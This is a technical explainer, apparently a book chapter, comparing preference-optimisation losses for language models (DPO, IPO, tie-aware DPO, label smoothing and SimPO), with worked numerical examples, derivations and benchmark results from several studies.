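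In a made-up example, the token vectors are (3, 1) for "No", (3.5, −1) for "Never" and (−3, 1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate stands for negation. A full step of (−0.5, 2) adds 0.5 to the score of "No", subtracts 3.75 from "Never" and adds 3.5 to "Yes". If their probabilities started at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at about 30%, 0.02% and 70%. The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now over a thousand times as probable as "Never", but the model mostly answers "Yes".

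For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden vectors along each answer, giving $H_w$ for the winner and $H_l$ for the loser, and combines them:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the winner's probability. The team tested this on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, chosen at five score levels. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by decline, and winners in the lowest-scoring sets gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the declines.

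Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness in the data cannot explain the result. They add that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

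### Adding the winner's likelihood, or removing similar pairs

A direct repair adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the winner, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the worked pair, the winner started at a log-probability of −64. DPO alone gives a lower loss when the winner falls to −74 (0.127) than when it rises to −60 (0.474). With the added term at $\lambda = 0.05$, the totals become 3.83 and 3.47, so the rise now has the lower loss. With $\lambda = 0.02$ the order would not change, so the repair depends on a well-chosen weight. The added term also keeps acting on the winner after DPO's own gradient has faded.

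In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusal rates. Removing similar pairs raised refusals further. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again above that. This repair therefore discarded at least 85% of the labelled data, though computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the dataset.

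Another drawback of the likelihood term is that it trains the model to imitate every winner, including one that is merely the less bad of two poor answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO overfits, and proves that DPO with this term also fails in that case.

Yan and colleagues tested a related repair, using separate values of $\beta$ for the winner and the loser so that the loser's probability falls more slowly. With 0.1 for the winner and 0.08 for the loser, a model with 33 billion parameters earned full marks on 30.1% of 2,000 mathematics questions, against 29.9% with ordinary DPO, a difference well within sampling error. On a poem-writing task, lowering the loser's $\beta$ improved results at first, but lowering it further made them worse. They suspect that very low values turn DPO into something close to fine-tuning on the winners.

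### Certain labels and the squared loss of IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace another failure to the labels. If a share $p$ of judges prefers the winner, the reward gap that best fits their choices is $\log(p/(1-p))$. This gap is 4.6 when 99% of judges agree and infinite when all of them do, in which case the best-fitting model gives the loser a probability of zero. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because the gap is still infinite after rescaling. The reference model therefore constrains the trained model less as the labels become more certain.

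Preference labels can overstate how much people agree. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, a single label still records a 100% preference, and three independent judges will all choose that answer 51% of the time. RLHF is less affected because, in practice, its reward model underfits such labels and produces finite rewards, which the KL penalty can still balance. DPO has no separate reward model to soften the labels.

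Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place both methods in a wider family, which maximises some increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability of winning, minus the usual KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$. Under this function, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. The team proposes $\Psi(p) = p$ instead, which never exceeds 1, and calls the result identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its loss is a squared error:

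$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the winner's log-ratio, meaning its log-probability under the trained model minus that under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the loser's.

The target of $1/(2\beta)$ comes from counting each pair in both directions. The target is $1/\beta$ for the winner against the loser and 0 for the loser against the winner, and the best compromise is halfway between them. With $\beta = 0.1$, this compromise is 5. The log-ratios in the worked pair are +4 and −1, so their difference is already 5 and the IPO loss is zero, whereas DPO would continue to widen the gap.

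When the reference model considers two answers to a prompt equally likely and one of them is always preferred, IPO's optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference by training on artificial problems with three possible outputs, and left language models to future work.

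*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities near the reference model's ratio, but still lets each probability drift from its reference value. Razin and colleagues found that winners' probabilities fell under IPO too. The loss also leaves some probabilities undetermined when the pairs omit possible outputs. If the data compare only two of three outputs, the IPO loss determines the ratio between those two but not the third output's probability, so infinitely many models reach the minimum.

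IPO, like DPO, can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero loss whenever the reference model favoured the loser by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. In the worked pair, the reference model favoured the loser by 39 and $1/(2\beta)$ is 5, so a model with zero loss still favours the loser by 34.

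IPO and DPO performed almost equally in the mathematics tests of Yan and colleagues. IPO earned full marks on 30.0% of questions in one set and 80.5% in another, compared with 29.9% and 80.2% for DPO. DPO did better than IPO on poems. IPO is still used where bounded preferences matter. For example, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a version of it because DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the KL term.

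### Ties and wrong labels

When judges see no real difference between two outputs, the ideal reward gap is 0. But every pair in a standard DPO dataset needs a winner, and the loss widens the gap in favor of whichever output was given that label. Developers usually avoid this problem by discarding close pairs. The Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses, and the Qwen2 team paired the outputs that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

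Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured the effect of keeping tied pairs in the training data. For translation from Chinese, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They ran similar tests on French translation and on Reddit summaries. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the trained models closer to the reference model, since half of the translation pairs now had an ideal gap of 0.

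The repair by Chen and colleagues replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with older ones that allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, the preferred output wins with probability $\sigma(u - \alpha)$, where $u$ is the reward gap, the other output wins with probability $\sigma(-u - \alpha)$, and otherwise they tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, so two outputs with equal rewards tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. For a pair marked as a tie, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is 0.

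This removed the loss of quality. The models performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference model. On new translations with $\beta = 0.1$, reward gaps from the Rao-Kupper model correctly identified 71.7% of tied pairs, compared with 33.1% for DPO trained only on clear pairs, but accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87.1% to 74.5%. The method needs tie labels, and a developer who only wants higher quality gains little by using it instead of discarding the ties.

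Wrong labels are harder to handle, because the weight in DPO's gradient is largest for pairs that the model ranks against the label. If the model correctly ranks a mislabelled pair by 3 points, that weight is 0.95. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

The smoothed loss has its minimum at $u = \log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The gap therefore stops growing even if every pair has only one label, so smoothing addresses the same fault as IPO. It does much less to reduce the effect of a wrong label. Smoothing subtracts only $\varepsilon$ from each pair's weight in the gradient, so the mislabelled pair still has a weight of 0.85. It also uses the same error rate for obvious pairs as for close ones, and a winner can still lose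 probability because the loss depends only on the gap.

### Quality that falls as training continues

Over-optimisation means that a model's score on its training objective keeps improving while the quality of its outputs declines. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in RLHF with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised generators against this imperfect copy, and tracked how the gold model scored the outputs.

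DPO's implicit reward is also an imperfect copy of the judges' preferences, fitted to a limited set of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, another loss that works directly on pairs. Bounding the reward gap, as IPO does, was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The experiments covered several limits on KL divergence and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but the team lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

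The DPO loss is a poor indicator of these failures. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics pairs for a second pass, it ranked every training pair correctly and the loss was very small. They interpreted this as overfitting. Developers can stop training early, but they need a separate measure of quality to decide when.

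A larger $\beta$ is the other obvious remedy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid over-optimisation, but that this prevents the model from making improvements the data would support. It proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when an output becomes much more probable than under the reference model. In theory, this allows a smaller $\beta$ without over-optimisation.

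### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Yan and colleagues tested how much worse DPO performs when the pairs come from outside sources instead of the model itself. They trained two Baichuan2 models on 5,826 mathematics problems. Winners came from either the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model or the dataset's own solutions, and losers came from either the same Baichuan2 model or Qwen, a weaker outside model. GPT-4 graded the answers to two test sets, MATH and SuperCLUE. The figures are the shares of answers that received full marks.

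| Winners | Losers | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

Pairs from Baichuan2 gave the best result in every column, though for the larger model on SuperCLUE they tied with pairs drawn entirely from other sources. The smaller model was trained on the larger model's outputs, so its pairs were not strictly on-policy. The team describes combining correct solutions from a dataset with the model's own mistakes as common practice, but doing so lowered the larger model's SuperCLUE score by 7.3 points. A likely reason is that the two sources differ in style as well as correctness.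 The larger model assigned an average log-probability of about −0.35 per token to its own answers and −1.43 to the dataset's solutions, so DPO could separate preferred from rejected solutions without learning any mathematics.

Pairs that start on-policy become outdated as the model changes, so online DPO replaces them throughout training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop: sample several responses to each prompt from the current model, score them with a reward model, pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, apply the DPO loss and repeat. This brings back the reward model and the repeated sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, along with any errors in the reward model.

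Many developers take a middle course. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) generates a batch of on-policy pairs before training, which avoids calling a judge during training and lets developers mix in older data. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to agents that carry out long research tasks, where online reinforcement learning is expensive. Its fine-tuned starting model attempts each task several times. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total, and this set stays fixed during training.

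How developers sample the pairs matters even with unlimited labels. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to separate the effects of the sampling method and the reference model, because IPO's optimum depends explicitly on both. This separation also makes it possible to analyse what happens when a deployed model is next trained on its own outputs.

The winner's probability can still fall when both outputs in a pair are newly sampled from the model being trained. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the winners' average log-probability fell only when both outputs came from Baichuan2, from −0.918 to −0.968 per token in the smaller model, and those runs gave the best results. Razin and colleagues also used the model's own outputs in their refusal experiment, but there the same kind of decline made the models less safe. A model that already refuses most unsafe requests tends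 to produce two refusals, so sampling from it creates many of the similar pairs that cause harmful displacement. Developers who sample new pairs therefore still have to filter out those that are too similar.

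## SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, uses the same preference pairs as DPO but no reference model. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens under the model being trained, and trains the model to score the winner above the loser by a fixed margin. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed it because they thought DPO trained the wrong quantity.

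### Ranking by reward and ranking by probability

DPO rewards an answer for being more probable than it was under the reference model. The reference model has no role once training is over, though, and the finished model writes text using only its own probabilities. Meng and colleagues argue that what guides generation is, approximately, the average log-probability per token:

$$\bar p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

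Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. DPO's reward can rank a pair correctly even when the loser has the higher average log-probability. Meng and colleagues found this in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by its own reward.

The example pair from the DPO section is one of these cases. The winner's log-probability of −60 over 40 tokens averages −1.5 per token, and the loser's −26 over 20 tokens averages −1.3. A typical token therefore has a probability of about 22% in the winner and 27% in the loser, yet the pair still counts as correctly ranked under DPO.

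This is weaker evidence against DPO than it may seem. Beam search, which builds several candidate answers at once and compares them, often ranks them by average log-probability. But the models in these experiments wrote their answers one token at a time, by sampling or by always taking the most probable token, and neither procedure calculates an average over the answer. A good answer may also contain unusual words that lower its average. Only experiments can show whether the mismatch makes outputs worse.

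### The loss and its gradient

Without a reference model, an answer's length can distort its reward. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's, and the reference value already reflects the answer's length. In the worked pair, the winner has a total log-probability 34 lower than the loser's, largely because it has twice as many tokens. If the reward were $\beta$ times this total, with $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap would be −3.4 and the pair's gradient weight would be 0.97. If the judge had preferred the shorter answer, the gap would be +3.4 and the weight 0.03. Training would therefore give more weight to pairs with longer winners and raise the probability of long texts in general.

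SimPO avoids this with length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

$$\hat r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In this reward, $\beta$ is only a scale, since there is no reference model to stay near. The loss then subtracts a target margin, $\gamma$ (gamma), from the reward gap:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

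The margin $\gamma$ puts the preferred output at a disadvantage, as home advantage does to a visiting team. With $\gamma = 1$, the preferred output has only a 27% chance of winning when the two rewards are equal, and its reward must be higher by 1 to bring that chance to 50%. Meng and colleagues took the idea from classifiers, where a wider margin between classes often improves accuracy on new data.

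With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the worked pair looks quite different from how it looked under DPO:

| | Winner's reward | Loser's reward | Gap after margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | −3.0 | −2.6 | −1.4 | 1.62 | 0.80 |

SimPO still treats the pair as an error. To meet the margin, the winner's average has to exceed the loser's by $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$, for example −1.2 against −1.7. Even then the loss is 0.69 and keeps falling as the gap widens, so the margin raises the gap required but gives training no stopping point, whereas IPO's squared loss does. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that, because SimPO leaves out the reference model, developers can never train it to convergence and must guard against overfitting.

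Like DPO, SimPO depends only on a difference. If both averages in the worked pair fell by 1, to −2.5 and −2.3, the loss would still be 1.62, so it does not prevent the winner's probability from falling.

The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta \, s_\theta \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

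with the weight

$$s_\theta = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \gamma\right)$$

The weight is large when the loser has the higher average log-probability, and the margin raises the weight for every pair. In the worked pair, SimPO multiplies each token's gradient by $2 \times 0.80 / 40 = 0.040$ for the winner and $2 \times 0.80 / 20 = 0.080$ for the loser. DPO uses $0.1 \times 0.38 = 0.038$ for every token of both answers. The factors are similar even though SimPO's $\beta$ is 20 times as large, because SimPO divides by length.

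Under DPO, each token in an answer contributes a term of the same size, so long answers can dominate training. SimPO averages over the tokens, which gives every answer the same total weight regardless of length. Meng and colleagues link DPO's weighting to earlier evidence that DPO exploits length bias, the tendency to reward an answer for being long.

### Four training set-ups

Meng and colleagues trained Base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the Base versions, they fine-tuned the raw model on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, and then trained it on the existing pairs in UltraFeedback. The prompts in UltraFeedback cover instructions, code, creative writing, mathematics and general knowledge. Its answers come from a range of language models, and GPT-4 scored them, mostly for helpfulness.

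For the Instruct versions, Meng and colleagues started from chat models that Mistral and Meta had released. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts but sampled five new answers to each from the model they were about to train. PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, scored the five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser. They did this once, before training, so the pairs were close to on-policy only at the start.

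Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for differences in length. The second test, Arena-Hard, consists of 500 technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo again judges the answers, this time against an older GPT-4 model's, and there is no correction for length. (A third benchmark, MT-Bench, barely distinguished the methods.)

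| Set-up | Start, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO's answer length compared with DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% | +26% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% | +21% |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% | +13% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% | −3% |

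On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's and 3.6 to 4.8 points higher than that of the best of eight other losses. The answer lengths come from the same benchmark. The raw win rates have standard deviations of about 1 to 1.4 points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead for Llama-3-Instruct was small, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. For Mistral-Instruct, another loss beat SimPO but produced much longer answers.

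Better preference labels helped as much as changing the loss. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct answers with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, above that of the original SimPO model, and SimPO's rose to 53.7%. Without length control, both methods had a win rate of 47.5%. Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and good preference data reduce the differences between losses.

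The SimPO paper also reports results for Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google, trained on newly sampled answers labelled by ArmoRM. Its length-controlled win rate was 51.1% before training, 67.8% after DPO and 72.4% after SimPO. On Arena-Hard, the DPO version scored 58.9% and the SimPO version 59.1%. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers, the SimPO version ranked 25th and the original model 36th. In September 2024 the SimPO version was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The gain over the original model therefore appeared in human votes as well as in GPT-4's judgments. The reported ranking doesn't include the DPO version, so it can't be used to compare DPO with SimPO.

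### Ablations and length bias

Meng and colleagues tested which part of SimPO mattered by removing each part in turn, and later by adding each to DPO. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
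| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, SimPO does worse than DPO and produces long, repetitive text. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer for Mistral-Base, though 6% shorter for Mistral-Instruct. The margin adds 4.7 points in one set-up and 1.2 in the other. SimPO beats DPO in both set-ups even without the margin.

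In the table, length-normalised DPO comes within half a point of SimPO on Mistral-Base, so most of SimPO's advantage there could come from length normalisation rather than from aligning the reward with generation. On Mistral-Instruct, however, length normalisation makes DPO worse. Meng and colleagues note that the UltraFeedback pairs used for Mistral-Base have a strong length bias, whereas winners and losers in the Mistral-Instruct pairs have similar lengths. If this explains the difference, length normalisation helps DPO mainly when the preferred responses tend to be longer.

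The SimPO paper also measured how SimPO without length normalisation treats pairs of different lengths. When the winner was shorter than the loser, the trained model tended to give the winner the lower average log-probability. The gradient weights of 0.97 and 0.03 would lead us to expect this, since training on total log-probabilities nearly ignores such pairs. With length normalisation, the winner had the higher average log-probability whatever the difference in length.

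Another measurement was the Spearman correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability. Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares how two quantities rank the same items. On answers not used in training, it was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The fine-tuned starting model had a correlation close to that of full SimPO. DPO's correlation is between the two SimPO values because its comparison with the reference model removes part of the effect of length.

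Despite the lower correlation, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups, by up to 26%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that SimPO does not substantially increase length. Meng and colleagues argue that length can't explain SimPO's success because its win rate is always higher with length control than without it. Their results support this for three set-ups, but for Mistral-Instruct the win rate falls from 34.8% to 32.1% once the benchmark corrects for length.

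### Choosing beta and gamma

The share of held-out pairs in which the winner has the higher reward is a poor guide to how large $\gamma$ should be. That share grew steadily with $\gamma$, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell. Larger margins also spread out the rewards and lowered the winners' average log-probability, which Meng and colleagues say can eventually make the model degenerate.

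They recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Several of their own final settings fall outside these ranges:

| Set-up | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
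| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM labels | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | $10^{-6}$ |

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is easier to interpret than $\gamma$ alone, because it is the difference in average log-probability at which the pair meets its margin. At a ratio of 0.80, the pair meets its margin when a typical token in the winner is 2.2 times as probable as one in the loser, compared with 1.13 times at a ratio of 0.12. For a fixed ratio, $\beta$ determines how sharply the loss changes around that point.

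SimPO can perform badly with a $\beta$ in DPO's usual range. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that performance collapsed with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and three passes over the data. The ratio of the margin to $\beta$ may explain why. With $\beta = 0.1$, even a small margin of 0.3 requires a difference of 3 in average log-probability, which makes a typical winning token about 20 times as probable as a losing one.

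The second setting also makes comparisons with DPO harder to judge, because a method with more settings has more chances to produce a high score. Meng and colleagues list search ranges with 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and three values of $\beta$ for DPO, with four learning rates for each method. Later work has tried to make results less sensitive to these settings. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such attempt, α-DPO, which blends the two losses using a number between 0 (SimPO) and 1 (DPO), but this number is another setting to choose.

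### Time and memory

Training Llama-3-Base on eight H100 GPUs took about 20% less time with SimPO than with a standard DPO implementation, and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU. This memory saving is much smaller than the 50% Lambert estimates for removing the reference model, presumably because training also stores gradients, optimiser data and intermediate results.

Meng and colleagues add that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if developers ran the reference model separately, but this was not standard practice. Running it separately would help less with running time, because the reference model would still have to process every answer once, and these experiments went through the data only once.

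### Mathematics and other tasks

The chat benchmarks do not capture every effect of the training. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, SimPO scored below the starting model in all four set-ups. The largest drop was for Llama-3-Instruct, from 68.7% to 50.7%. SimPO and DPO scored about the same on Llama-3-Instruct (50.7% and 49.8%) and Mistral-Base (22.2% and 21.8%), but SimPO was clearly worse than DPO on Mistral-Instruct (35.3% against 40.3%) and Llama-3-Base (31.5% against 38.7%).

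Other abilities changed less or improved. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 1.5 points under SimPO. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions, rose in every set-up, by 14 points for Llama-3-Base.

After users reported weak results on MMLU and GSM8K from the released Llama-3 models, the team retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates. They ran both benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

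| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate $10^{-6}$ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The model that achieved the headline 53.7% result had lost 21 points in mathematics. Halving the learning rate prevented nearly all of that loss but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points. By contrast, Gemma-2-9B scored 87.4% on GSM8K before SimPO and between 87.4% and 88.3% afterwards at all three learning rates tested.

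One possible cause is that the winner's probability falls, as it also does with DPO, since a right and a wrong answer in mathematics can differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". In support of this explanation, adding the supervised fine-tuning loss on winners to SimPO raised Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% with the ArmoRM labels, but it cut the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

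### Later comparisons with DPO

The original SimPO results date from 2024 and depend heavily on GPT-4 models as judges. The GPT-4 version behind the AlpacaEval 2 scores has since been retired, and Yang and colleagues had to switch to GPT-4.1 for part of their 2026 work on DPO and RLHF. Newer win rates therefore can't be compared with the old ones, and the useful evidence comes from studies that trained models with both SimPO and DPO.

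Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, tested how much each loss depends on its settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on another, with a reward model as the judge. DPO and SimPO were close at their best settings, with SimPO's answer winning 51.1% of direct comparisons and DPO's winning 47.5%. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues found in most of their set-ups. When each method used a setting at its 75th percentile, DPO's share fell to 44.3%. A developer who can do only a few training runs may therefore benefit more from SimPO than the results at the best settings suggest.

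Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found even less difference between SimPO and DPO in a larger comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned eight losses under the same procedure, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On Reddit posts, SimPO's summaries beat the dataset's own in 91.6% of comparisons, and DPO's did in 91.2%. On Arena-Hard, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 21.5% with SimPO and 19.0% with DPO, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

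Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. This slightly understates the results for SimPO, which had the highest Arena-Hard score for both the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral-7B. They found a clearer difference between two types of loss. On the two larger models, losses that compare the winner with the loser, as DPO and SimPO both do, did better than losses that raise or lower each output's score separately.

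In other studies, SimPO did worse than DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a small model's answer was the winner and an even smaller model's was the loser. Across 11 benchmarks, SimPO averaged 62.4 and DPO 63.4, and both improved on the starting model by at least 5 points. DPO's lead was much larger on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1% against 28.4%), the benchmark on which SimPO had originally done best. SimPO did better on the two coding tests.

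*Tulu 3* (2024) also tests DPO and SimPO, along with length-normalised DPO, which combines SimPO's division by length with DPO's reference model. It reports that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint.

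## What the reference model does, and other losses that drop it

Length-normalised DPO, the loss that did best in the Tulu 3 tests, differs from SimPO only in that it subtracts a term based on the reference model's log-probabilities instead of a constant. Rearranging the DPO loss shows that this term and SimPO's constant both work as margins.

### A separate margin for every pair

Meng and colleagues move the reference model's log-probabilities to the end of the DPO loss:

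$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(g_\theta - \gamma_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

$$g_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the gap between winner and loser under the trained model alone. Apart from length normalisation, this is the SimPO loss with $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\gamma$. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, while DPO's margin depends on how the reference model ranks each pair.

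In the worked pair, the reference model's log-probabilities are −64 for the winner and −25 for the loser, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is −3.9. With a negative margin, the winner can remain less probable than the loser, provided that training has narrowed the difference. If the judge had preferred the shorter answer, the margin would be +3.9, and training would have to widen a difference that already favored that answer.

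Much of that −3.9 comes from length. With length normalisation and $\beta = 2$, the reference averages are −1.6 and −1.25, and the margin is −0.7.

| Loss | Gap before the margin | Margin | Gap after the margin | Loss value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | −3.4 | −3.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Length-normalised DPO, $\beta = 2$ | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | −0.4 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 1.62 |

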